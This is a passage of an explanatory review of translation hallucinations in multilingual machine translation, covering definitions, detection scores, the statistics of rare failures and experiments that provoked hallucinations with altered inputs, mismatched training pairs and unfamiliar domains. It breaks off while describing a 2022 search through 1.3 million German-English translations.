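# Rare hallucinations in multilingual machine translation: how failure inputs are found with noisy text and adversarial selection

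## What a translation hallucination is and why rare ones are hard to count

A machine translation system hallucinates when the content of its translation, or of part of it, is detached from the source text. Most translation mistakes, such as a wrong word, a clumsy phrase or a missing clause, are still recognizable attempts to translate the source.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give an example from a German-English system they trained. The German sentence was a complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The system translated it as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

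A reader who doesn't know German has no way to notice the error, because the English is grammatical and plausible and even has the right city. If the system had instead written "tram" for "underground", that would be a mistranslation, because the error could be traced to a German word. The annotators of HalOmi, a later test set, count a word as hallucinated only when they can find no connection to any source word. If the English had mentioned buses but left out the underground, that would be an omission, meaning source content that is missing from the translation. Some earlier researchers counted omissions as hallucinations, but Guerreiro and colleagues do not. They also exclude garbled names and dates, because they consider a garbled name to be an attempt to translate something.

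They divide hallucinations into two main kinds. Detached hallucinations are largely fluent but mostly or wholly unrelated to the source. The Stockholm sentence is "strongly" detached because the translation keeps the city. A "fully" detached translation keeps nothing from the source. For example, the same system translated a sentence about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Oscillatory hallucinations wrongly repeat words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

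Some of these categories are harder to label consistently than others. When two professional translators labeled the same 400 translations, their agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Counts of these partly detached translations therefore depend a good deal on who labels them.

The Stockholm case is also a natural hallucination, because the system was unmodified and nobody had altered the sentence to cause an error. The German contains a small slip, a singular verb with a plural subject, but whether this mattered is unknown. The system was able to translate the sentence. When the researchers generated new versions with random parts of the network switched off, they obtained a correct sentence about expensive metro tickets. They found the same for most of the hallucinations they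 retried, and attributed these failures more to bad luck during generation than to a deep defect in the model. A list of failure inputs is therefore specific to a particular model and a particular way of running it.

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have made translation hallucinations somewhat harder to define. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe outputs they encountered at a commercial translation provider. Some were refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with profanity in it. Others added chatter around a good translation. The hardest to catch were fluent, largely correct translations with a couple of extra words. For example, an English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation added North Korea. They place these in a new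 category, "minimally detached", below partial detachment. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) widens the term "hallucination" further, to any failure to follow the instruction to translate, including output in the wrong language.

### How a translation can drift away from its source

Translation systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard design, which Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, set out, an encoder turns the source tokens into a sequence of vectors. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from two inputs: the encoded source and the tokens that it has already produced. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

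$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the output so far. The system needs the source to have something to translate and the output so far to produce a grammatical sentence, but the formula does not fix how much weight each one gets.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much English-French systems rely on the source sentence and how much on their own earlier output. Their method splits each prediction into shares that sum to 1, some for source tokens and some for earlier output tokens. The first token depends wholly on the source because there is no output yet. The source's share then declines as the translation grows, which is reasonable because most of the choices are already made and fluency matters more. When they replaced the beginning of the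 translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, even a single random token caused a large drop in the source's share at every later position. They also found that the source's share was larger in systems trained on more data.

One bad token can have such an effect partly because of how the decoder is trained. In training, it predicts each token of a human translation given the correct tokens before it. In use, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, which training did not prepare it for. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on medical text and gave it sentences from other fields. They then compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same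 length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once a translation had started wrongly, continuing wrongly barely lowered its probability.

This may explain the Stockholm case, though nobody measured it for that sentence. Once the output begins "The hotel", the words "is located in the centre of" are very likely to follow in English, regardless of the German source. The model needs the source again only for the name of the city.

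These experiments used small systems from 2020. Language models also generate token by token, with the source sentence in the prompt, so the same two influences are present. The 2020 measurements don't establish how those influences balance in a current model.

### Multilingual systems and resource levels

Much of the early work concerned systems for a single language pair. Two families of dedicated multilingual systems matter for later work. Fan and colleagues built the first, M2M-100, at Facebook AI in 2020. It translates directly between any two of 100 languages, for a total of 9,900 directions, and was trained on 7.5 billion sentences. Its successor from Meta AI, NLLB-200, extended coverage to about 200 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2022), which presents NLLB-200, describes hallucinated translations as infrequent but with an outsized effect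 on the person reading them.

A dedicated translation system learns from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from ordinary text in many languages, with English heavily overrepresented, and translates when a user asks it to. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, using M2M-100 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

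Hallucinations are rare only in high-resource language pairs, which have plenty of parallel text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were prevalent when language models translated from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with very little parallel text. For conversational medical text, in many cases every output was fully hallucinated. Failures are easy to find in such languages, so the counting problem described below applies to high-resource pairs.

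What counts as high-resource depends on the study. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, sort languages by the number of publicly available sentence pairs with English:

- high: more than 100 million (only six languages, namely French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish)
- medium: 1 million to 100 million
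- low: 100,000 to 1 million
- very low: fewer than 100,000

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) adopt this scale but merge the bottom two levels. NLLB Team and colleagues instead use a single cutoff, classing a language as low-resource if it has fewer than 1 million public sentence pairs with any other language in their set. This makes 150 of their languages low-resource and the rest high-resource.

A language's resource label can therefore depend on the scale used. Arabic and Chinese are medium on the first scale, with 25 million and 38 million sentence pairs, yet *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) lists them as high-resource. The difference is larger for Croatian, which is in the very low group by Goyal and colleagues' count of 42,200 pairs but high-resource in the NLLB classification. A claim such as "high-resource pairs almost never hallucinate" therefore needs to list the languages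 it covers.

### The arithmetic of rarity

FLORES-101 is the usual test set for comparing many languages at once. Professional translators translated 3,001 sentences from English Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage into 101 languages. Two of its three parts are free to download, the development set (997 sentences) and the development test set (1,012), which together give 2,009 sentences per translation direction. That is plenty for measuring average quality but very little for counting rare hallucinations.

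Suppose that each of $n$ translations independently has probability $p$, the hallucination rate, of being hallucinated. The probability of seeing no hallucinations is then $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 0.01%, the expected number of hallucinations in 2,009 translated sentences is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is $0.9999^{2009} \approx 0.82$.

| True rate | Expected cases in 2,009 sentences | Chance of seeing none | Sentences needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
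|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | practically 0 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 13% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 98% | 300,000 |

When a test finds no hallucinations, the same formula gives an upper bound on their rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a test of $n$ sentences would have only a 5% chance of finding none. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$. For 2,009 sentences, this is 0.15%. Finding no hallucinations in that many sentences is thus compatible with a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand hallucinations a day in a system that produces a million translations daily.

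Finding one case in 2,009 doesn't give a precise rate either. The measured rate is 0.05%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.001% to 0.28%, a factor of about 200. Comparing two systems is even harder. If one hallucinates at a rate of 0.01% and the other at 0.005%, the expected counts are 0.2 and 0.1, so the test set is too small to show which hallucinates less.

Pooling ten directions yields 20,090 translations and a bound of about 0.015%, but the true bound is looser because the translations are not independent. They come from the same 2,009 sentences in different languages, passed through the same model, and a sentence that triggers a hallucination in one direction may do so in others. The pooled figure is also an average, so it could be low even if one direction has a high hallucination rate.

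Two further assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that whoever checks the translations recognizes every hallucination. If the check catches only half of them, zero detections rule out only rates above 0.3%. The second is that the sentences being translated resemble those in the test set. Goyal and colleagues deliberately avoided very short or malformed segments when they chose theirs, and finding no hallucinations in edited prose is weak evidence about comments full of typos.

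Ordinary quality scores don't make rare hallucinations easier to count, because they average over the whole test set. One absurd translation among two thousand barely changes the average.

### Scores for ranking suspicious translations

If 0.01% of translations are hallucinations, a bilingual reader would have to check about 10,000 translations to find each one. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors, which automatically score and rank translations by how likely they are to be hallucinated, so that people need to read only those ranked highest.

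Seq-Logprob, the simplest, is the average log-probability that a system gives to the tokens of its own translation:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

If the tokens of a four-token translation have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.36, which average −0.20. A second translation, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, averages −1.11, so it ranks as more suspicious. Without dividing by length, a twenty-token translation with the same average as the first would score about −4.0, close to the second translation's −4.4, merely because it is long. The score needs little extra computation, since the system computes these probabilities anyway. It relies on the hypothesis that a model is not confident when it hallucinates, so it would miss a confident hallucination.

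The other detectors look for different symptoms:

- **Source contribution (ALTI).** For each output token, ALTI estimates what share of the prediction came from the source tokens taken together, and then averages over the translation; a low average indicates detachment.
- **Sentence similarity (LaBSE, LASER).** Each of these models converts the source and the translation into vectors that represent meaning across languages, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them.
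- **Quality estimation (COMET-QE, BLASER-QE).** These are trained models that predict how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone, without a human translation to compare against; BLASER-QE makes its prediction from multilingual sentence vectors.
- **Repeated n-gram count.** An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the usual rule flags a translation if its most repeated four-token run occurs at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source.

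The last test detects only oscillation, so the Stockholm sentence passes it. A translation that repeats the same four-word phrase three times fails when the source has no repetition.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes internal detectors from external ones. Internal detectors, such as Seq-Logprob and ALTI, use only information from the model that made the translation, so a researcher needs access to that model's workings, which companies often don't give. External detectors, such as LaBSE, LASER and the quality estimators, can check any system's translations, but they depend on a second model that must handle both languages, which is difficult when one of them has little text. External detectors also miss some errors in high-resource languages. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE inadequate for slight, on-topic additions,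 which is unsurprising, since a sentence with "North Korea" inserted still means nearly the same thing.

### Finding rare cases

Researchers have dealt with rarity in three ways. The first is to alter the input by misspelling a word, changing some capitals or inserting a stray token, then compare the translations before and after. If the quality collapses, they call the result a hallucination under perturbation. This definition requires only a collapse in quality, so the bad translation may still be related to its source. The method shows that a model is fragile when its input is altered, but the measured rate depends on which alterations the researchers chose.

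Another approach is to leave sentences unaltered and test the system on a different kind of text. Wang and Sennrich tested a medical system on subtitles and the Koran, and noisy online comments are another example of such text. The failures are natural, but their frequency reflects how the system performs outside its usual domain.

Another method is to translate a lot of text and have people check only the translations that detectors flag as suspicious, as Guerreiro, Voita and Martins did to find the Stockholm hotel example. This method comes closest to ordinary use, but readers never see hallucinations that the detectors score as normal. The share of hallucinations among the selected translations is also not the rate across all translations. Suppose that detectors pick the worst 5,000 of a million translations and readers confirm 100 hallucinations. That is 2% of the selection but only 0.01%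 of the million, and the 0.01% is a minimum because nobody read the other 995,000.

Dale and colleagues combined these approaches for HalOmi by translating noisy comments and then favoring the translations that detectors scored worst. Such work is sometimes called "adversarial", which in the search for translation hallucinations mostly means that researchers select unaltered text because a system failed on it or a detector gave its translation a bad score. In computer security, the word suggests a hostile user crafting inputs to break a system.

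## Early experiments that induced hallucinations with altered sentences, bad training data and unfamiliar domains

Because hallucinations are rare, several research groups between 2018 and 2023 studied them by creating conditions that made them common. Some altered the source sentences, some added wrong translations to the training data, and others tested systems on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on. These systems were mostly small by present standards and each handled a single language pair, so the hallucination rates may not apply to current systems.

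### One stray token

The Google study *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) found that inserting a single token into a source sentence could produce a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Most later papers cite the study as Lee et al. Its main system was a German-English recurrent network, a design that the Transformer has since replaced.

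To search automatically, the researchers needed a measure of how much two translations have in common. The traditional one is BLEU, which counts the words and runs of words that a translation shares with another, usually a human one. It goes from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the study, the researchers adjusted BLEU to count only single words (with weight 1.0) and pairs of neighboring words (0.8), so that it mainly registers whether two sentences share any words at all. The search then went as follows:

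1. Translate a test sentence and compare the result with the human translation. If the adjusted BLEU is 0.09 or less, drop the sentence, because the system could not translate it in the first place.
2. Pick a token to insert. The candidates were the 100 most common tokens, the 100 least common, 100 random ones from in between, and punctuation marks.
3. Insert it at the beginning of the source sentence, at the end, in the second-to-last position, or at a random point in the middle.
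4. Translate the altered sentence and compare the result with the system's own earlier translation. If the adjusted BLEU is 0.01 or less, which means almost no words in common, count a hallucination.

With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, the researchers could make the system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a standard 2016 test set. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations as it goes and picks the most probable at the end, they could do so on 48%. They could make a very small Transformer hallucinate on 15%.

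These figures are much higher than the chance that a single random token ruins a translation. The version of the algorithm printed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) tries every token in the set on each sentence, and one success is enough. If 300 tokens each had an independent 0.4% chance of breaking a given sentence, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.996^{300} \approx 0.70$. A rate near 70% is therefore compatible with a system that fails on only 4 insertions in 1,000.

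The rule in step 4 also catches some failures that are not hallucinations in the sense of detached content, such as translations that stay largely in German or stop almost immediately. Raunak and colleagues leave both kinds out of their own categories.

The effect of an inserted token depends on its position. Raunak and colleagues inserted tokens only at the beginning of a sentence, because they took the 2018 experiments to show that this triggered hallucinations most reliably. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a Romanian-English system, tested by inserting a placeholder for an unknown word at various positions in 200 sentences that the system had translated well. Translation quality fell sharply, but it fell less when the placeholder came later in the sentence.

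The most effective remedy in the 2018 study was to add an altered copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training data. This protected the system mainly against the kinds of token and the positions used in those copies. A low hallucination rate on one list of alterations may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on others.

### Misspellings, capitals and what happens inside the model

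Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, used a stronger system, an English-Chinese Transformer trained on 18 million sentence pairs. They took 50,000 pairs from its training data and separately altered the English in three ways: deleting characters with probability 0.1 to misspell words, capitalizing the first letters of words with probability 0.1, and inserting one random token at the beginning. Capital letters had caused severe errors in earlier work on restaurant reviews.

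They used the 2018 counting rule but set a stricter requirement for the first translation, whose BLEU against the human translation had to exceed 0.3. The BLEU between the translations before and after the change had to be below 0.03. They also excluded outputs that mostly copied the English. In one example, a sentence about Republicans Abroad not holding an election lost a few letters ("Repulicans", "runing", "simila"). The Chinese output said that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their jurisdiction, which looks like boilerplate from a website.

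| Alteration | Hallucinations found | Share of the 50,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 623 | 1.2% |
| Capitalizing first letters | 270 | 0.5% |
| Inserting a token at the beginning | 1,307 | 2.6% |

The shares slightly understate the failure rates, because the 50,000 sentences include some whose first translation was not good enough to count. Even so, 2.6% is far below 73%. The 2.6% came from a better system and from trying one token per sentence instead of making hundreds of attempts.

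Xu and colleagues mainly wanted pairs of good and hallucinated translations of nearly the same sentence, so that they could compare how the model worked in each case. They used Voita and colleagues' method to measure the source's share of each prediction. This share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, although it should be lower if a hallucinating model relies too little on the source.

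The difference may come from how the researchers caused the failure. Voita and colleagues forced a random beginning onto the translation and left the source intact. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a similar experiment, which inserted an unknown-word token into the output and counted a hallucination when BLEU fell from at least 20 to at most 3 on the 100-point scale. In those cases, too, the model largely ignored the source. So disturbing the output reduces the source's influence, which apparently doesn't always happen when the source is disturbed. A detector that looks only for a low source share could miss hallucinations like those Xu and colleagues produced.

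They did find two other symptoms. The model relied on a small number of source tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings were scattered throughout. Those tokens also kept nearly the same influence from one output token to the next, whereas in a normal translation the influential source tokens change as the model translates different parts of the sentence.

To measure this, the researchers averaged the source contributions over short stretches of one to three output tokens and computed the cosine similarity between neighboring stretches. The similarity was higher in hallucinations by 3.2 standard deviations when the output was repetitive, and by 2.2 when it was not. The second figure is more informative, because a model that repeats a phrase can be expected to repeat its internal pattern too.

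### Memorized training sentences

Some sentences trigger hallucinations much more easily than others when altered, and none of these findings explain why. Raunak and colleagues proposed that the vulnerable sentences are those the model has memorized. A model that has stored a translation for one exact input, instead of learning a general way to translate it, may be unable to handle a change as small as an extra word.

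To estimate memorization, they adapted a method from image classification. For a training pair $i$ in a training set $S$, the memorization value is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{h \leftarrow A(S)}\big[M(h,i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}\big[M(h,i)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $h$ is a model it produces, and $M(h,i)$ measures how closely the model's translation of the source in pair $i$ matches the human translation. The first term is the average score of models trained with the pair, and the second is the average score of models trained without it. If both groups translate the sentence equally well, the value is 0, and the model did not need that pair to learn the translation.

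Training two sets of models for each of 160,000 pairs would take too much computation. The researchers instead trained ten small German-English Transformers, each on a random 101,000 pairs from a corpus of translated talks. Every pair was then in the training data of some models and missing from that of others, so the researchers could use the same ten models for all pairs. The results are noisy because a typical pair was missing from only three or four of the ten. The researchers ignored pairs that were missing from fewer than two.

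The German for "they have the same brain, and the same eeg" had a value of 0.0. At the other extreme, "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the human translator translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94. That translation is hard to guess without having seen it. Since the score $M$ lies between 0 and 1, models trained without that pair must have averaged 0.06 or less on it.

Raunak and colleagues then compared the 100 most memorized sentences with 100 random ones from the rest. They inserted 30 common tokens, one at a time, at the beginning of each sentence and applied the 2018 thresholds of 0.09 and 0.01. At least one insertion led to a hallucination for 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones. In total, the memorized sentences led to 431 hallucinations, out of at most 3,000 insertions, and the random sentences led to one.

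The gap depends on the choice of $M$. The figures above use chrF, which measures overlap in runs of characters. The result was 42 against 2 with BLEU, but only 8 against 4 when the whole translation had to match exactly. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to the coarseness of the exact-match test, which seems reasonable because that test gives no credit for a nearly perfect translation.

It is less clear that memorization itself causes the hallucinations. The most memorized sentences include chants, sums and bits of repeated dialogue, which may be more likely to trigger them because they are odd. The study compares these sentences with random ones but not with equally odd sentences that the model had not memorized, so it cannot separate the two explanations. All the tested sentences also came from the training data, whereas users mostly enter sentences that are new to the system.

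### Mismatched pairs in the training data

Large training sets come mostly from the web. Software pairs sentences that appear to be translations of each other, and some of the pairs are wrong. Raunak and colleagues tested whether specific kinds of mismatch lead to specific kinds of hallucination on unaltered sentences. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs (about 12% of the total) to 160,000 good ones, and trained a separate model for each of four patterns of mismatch, in which the source sentences, the translations, both or neither repeat.

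They then had each model translate 21 German sentences and checked the output by hand. The BLEU scores are for an ordinary test set.

| Mismatched pairs added | Test-set BLEU | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | no hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 33.8 | 7 hallucinations, none of them oscillatory |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 33.3 | 9 hallucinations, of which 8 copied a training translation word for word and 1 was oscillatory |
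| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 34.0 | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | 33.9 | the memorized wrong translations |

One of the 21 sentences means that this is an unpleasant situation we want to avoid in future. The model trained on shared wrong translations produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." The model trained on many wrong translations per source produced a string of fragments about the US and the past two decades.

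In the last two rows of the table, the training data included the 21 test sentences with wrong translations, so those models' failure on them is unsurprising, but how they failed is informative. A model given a thousand unrelated translations of one sentence cannot learn any of them, and it probably learns only which phrases are common, then repeats those. The other two noisy models were not trained on the 21 sentences, so bad pairs had damaged the translation of sentences outside the training data.

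The counts are small, so the difference between 7 and 9 hallucinations is not meaningful. In the English-German direction the counts fell to 3 and 2, but the model with many wrong translations per source still produced 10 oscillatory outputs. The link between many wrong translations per source and oscillation is therefore well supported, more so than the link between shared wrong translations and word-for-word copies.

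One noisy model scored 0.4 BLEU points below the clean model, and the other three scored slightly above it. A developer who looked only at these test scores would have had no reason to suspect that an eighth of the training data was wrong.

Bad pairs can also spread from one system to the next, because developers often train on text that another system has translated. In back-translation, a system translates target-language text into the source language, and the results become extra training pairs. In distillation, a new system learns from an older system's translations instead of human ones. Raunak and colleagues ran both procedures with their noisy models and counted suspect outputs automatically. They counted an output if it was among the 1% least similar in meaning to its source, according to LASER, and also either contained suspicious repetition or matched the output for another source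 sentence.

For distillation, each model translated the original 160,000 German sentences. By this rule, the human translations contained 41 suspect cases, the clean model's translations contained 120, and those of the model trained on shared wrong translations contained 688. The other noisy models produced 119 to 136, close to the clean model's count.

The models translated a million English sentences into German for back-translation. The model trained on shared wrong translations produced 7,280 suspect outputs, and the model trained on different wrong translations produced 5,009. The two models whose noise involved only 21 source sentences produced 3 and 12. That noise probably does little harm when none of the 21 sentences appears in the new text.

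The rule considers only the least similar 1%, so it could count at most 10,000 cases in a million. The count of 7,280 is close to that limit, so the true number may be higher. The same model also gave over 176,000 translations that it repeated for at least one other source sentence, though many of these may be harmless, as when two source sentences are different ways of saying thank you. The researchers showed that the contamination reaches the next training set, but they did not train another system on that data to measure how much it harms the next model.

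### Medical systems and the Koran

A sentence without errors can still be unlike the training data. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English Transformer on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text and tested it on medical text, software documentation, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The model translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a statement about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment. In a sentence about Turkish and Chinese production, it translated "Chinese" as "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a cell type common in drug manufacturing.

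The lead author judged 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had made them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent and its content was inadequate. The researchers mixed in human translations as a control. For comparison, they also built an older, phrase-based statistical system, which assembles a translation from stored phrases and has to account for every part of the source.

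Wang and Sennrich used the same data and definition the following year, with two annotators and 500 out-of-domain translations per system. They trained the Transformer with and without label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from assigning too much probability to a single output.

| Translations | Study | In-domain hallucination rate | Out-of-domain hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
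| Human | Müller and colleagues | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | Müller and colleagues | 1% | 4% |
| Transformer | Müller and colleagues | 2% | 35% |
| Transformer without label smoothing | Wang and Sennrich | 2% | 35% |
| Transformer with label smoothing | Wang and Sennrich | 1% | 33% |

Professional translations presumably contain few hallucinations, so the 2% rate in the human row reflects wrongly matched sentences or the annotator's own errors. The Transformer's 2% on medical text is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but its 35% in other domains is far higher than such errors would explain.

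The statistical system and the Transformer had nearly the same low average BLEU outside medicine, 11.8 and 11.7. The statistical system tended to produce broken English that kept some of the content, while the Transformer produced better English about something else, which is worse for a reader who doesn't know German.

Unknown words explain only part of the drop. About 20% of the words in the software text were missing from the medical training data, compared with 19% in the Koran and 18% in the subtitles. Yet the Transformer scored 17.1 BLEU on the software text and only 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on the subtitles.

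Wang and Sennrich examined another possible cause, exposure bias, which is the decoder's lack of practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Their probability measurements suggest why it does little harm on familiar text. In the first few tokens, the correct translation was more probable than an unrelated sentence by a much larger margin on the familiar medical text than on unfamiliar text, so a wrong start was unlikely.

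To test whether exposure bias was to blame, they continued the training with a method that exposes the model to its own output. Minimum risk training draws several candidate translations from the model and minimizes the expected loss over them:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y} \in C(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

The set $C(x)$ contains the candidates for source $x$ (four, in these experiments), and $\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability for each candidate, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The loss $\Delta$ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score against the human translation $y$. Training lowers $R$ by moving probability from bad candidates to good ones. A candidate that starts wrongly and continues fluently gets a high loss, whereas standard training never generates such a candidate.

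The out-of-domain hallucination rate fell from 33% to 26% with label smoothing, and from 35% to 29% without it. The new method also rewards BLEU directly, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the method brought no consistent gain in BLEU on medical text, where exposure bias should matter little. The larger problem for the exposure-bias explanation is that about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich themselves call exposure bias only partially to blame. Müller and colleagues got a similar reduction, from 35% to 29%, by training the system to recover the source sentence from its own translation.

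Beam size also affected the hallucination rate. With label smoothing and standard training, the out-of-domain rate was 27% when the decoder kept one partial translation, 33% with four and 39% with fifty. According to the researchers, a wrong start normally drops out early because of its low probability, but a wide beam keeps it long enough to reach later tokens, where being wrong carries no penalty. In the 2018 experiments with inserted tokens, beam search had the opposite effect and lowered the rate from 73% to 48%. The systems also differed, but the results suggest that a setting that helps against inserted tokens may not help with unfamiliar text.

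### Reddit comments

User-written text combines an unfamiliar style with errors. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) describes systems entered in a competition to translate Reddit comments, which the organizers had selected because they were noisy. The comments contain slang, typos, emojis, missing capitals and words in capitals for emphasis. An early version of the French-English Transformer translated a French comment meaning "You got yourself a champion it seems!" as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!"

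Most of the system's hallucinations were variants of the same few phrases. The researchers searched the training data for those phrases and found that all of them came from CommonCrawl, a collection of text from the web that made up only 8% of the training lines. They then retrained the system with various filters and counted the hallucinations on the competition's test comments:

| Training data | Hallucinations | BLEU |
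|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 46 | 34.4 |
| Without pairs in the wrong language | 29 | 37.7 |
| Also without pairs of very unequal length | 10 | 39.6 |
| Also without CommonCrawl pairs that look misaligned to a trained model | 0 | 38.7 |
| With the language and length filters, but no CommonCrawl at all | 0 | 35.2 |

Bérard and colleagues had noticed that when a model hallucinated, its attention (the weights with which the decoder draws on each source token) settled almost entirely on the end-of-sentence marker. The same pattern appears when a model is forced to produce a wrong translation from the training data. To find misaligned pairs, they therefore forced a model to reproduce each CommonCrawl translation and removed the pairs with the most suspicious attention. This worked for cleaning data, but the pattern may not hold for all hallucinations. When Xu and colleagues measured contributions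 in the hallucinations they had induced, the end marker had a slightly smaller share than in normal translations, 10.8% against 11.2%.

All three filters together removed only 12% of the lines. The hallucinations on that test set disappeared, even though the comments were as noisy as before. Noisy input exposed the problem, but bad training pairs supplied the hallucinated phrases and were apparently the main cause. This fits the later experiment by Raunak and colleagues, in which the model reproduced word for word the wrong translations that were paired with many sources.

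The system with the best BLEU had 10 hallucinations, so choosing by BLEU alone would have missed the version with the fewest. The cleaning also did not solve the problem for user-written text in general. *Machine Translation of Restaurant Reviews* (2019) still lists hallucinations among the serious errors of its adapted systems, along with missing negations and unrecognized names.

### Whether induced failures resemble the ones users meet

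These experiments may have studied failures that are unlikely in normal use. People rarely start a sentence with a random token or knowingly use a medical system to translate the Koran. The results give this concern some support, since the source sentence's influence on the translation and the effect of beam search both depended on how researchers provoked the failure.

Xu and colleagues partly tested this resemblance. They trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations under perturbation. Its inputs were the internal symptoms described above. They then tried it on translations of unaltered text, using TED talks for English-Chinese and European Union legislation for German-English. Three annotators had labeled these translations. Given a random hallucination and a random other translation from this set, the detector ranks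 the hallucination as more suspicious 97% of the time for English-Chinese and 91% for German-English.

So at least some symptoms carry over from altered sentences to unaltered ones. But the test set was out-of-domain and consisted mostly of translations with bad automatic scores, so it too differed from ordinary use. The researchers also had the English-Chinese system translate 10,000 news sentences, which were close to its training data. They paired their detector with others and counted a translation only if both detectors flagged it. One pair flagged 9 translations with 89% precision, and another flagged 12 with 83% precision. These results imply about 8 and 10 real hallucinations, or at least roughly one in a thousand sentences. Later work on HalOmi compared induced and natural failures more directly, and Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the altered-sentence and medical tests on much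 larger systems.

The objection has less force against the work on training data. Raunak and colleagues caused hallucinations on unaltered sentences by adding bad sentence pairs to the training data, and Bérard and colleagues eliminated hallucinations on real comments by removing such pairs. Unfamiliar domains also arise in practice. Müller and colleagues point out that many languages have parallel text in only a few domains. For Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers, they had 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly law and government press releases, so even a blog post would be outside the domain of a system trained on them.

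## The search through 1.3 million German-English translations

The experiments described so far made hallucinations common so that researchers could study them. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, the 2022 study that the Stockholm example comes from, Guerreiro and colleagues instead searched for hallucinations that nobody had provoked. They trained an ordinary German-English system and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences similar to its training data. People read 3,415 of the translations and found 294 hallucinations.

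### The system and its test sentences

The researchers started from the 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs of WMT18, the 2018 edition of a yearly translation competition, excluding the large ParaCrawl web collection. They trained a Transformer on a random two thirds of the pairs and held out the rest for the search. The model had about 77 million parameters and took less than 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

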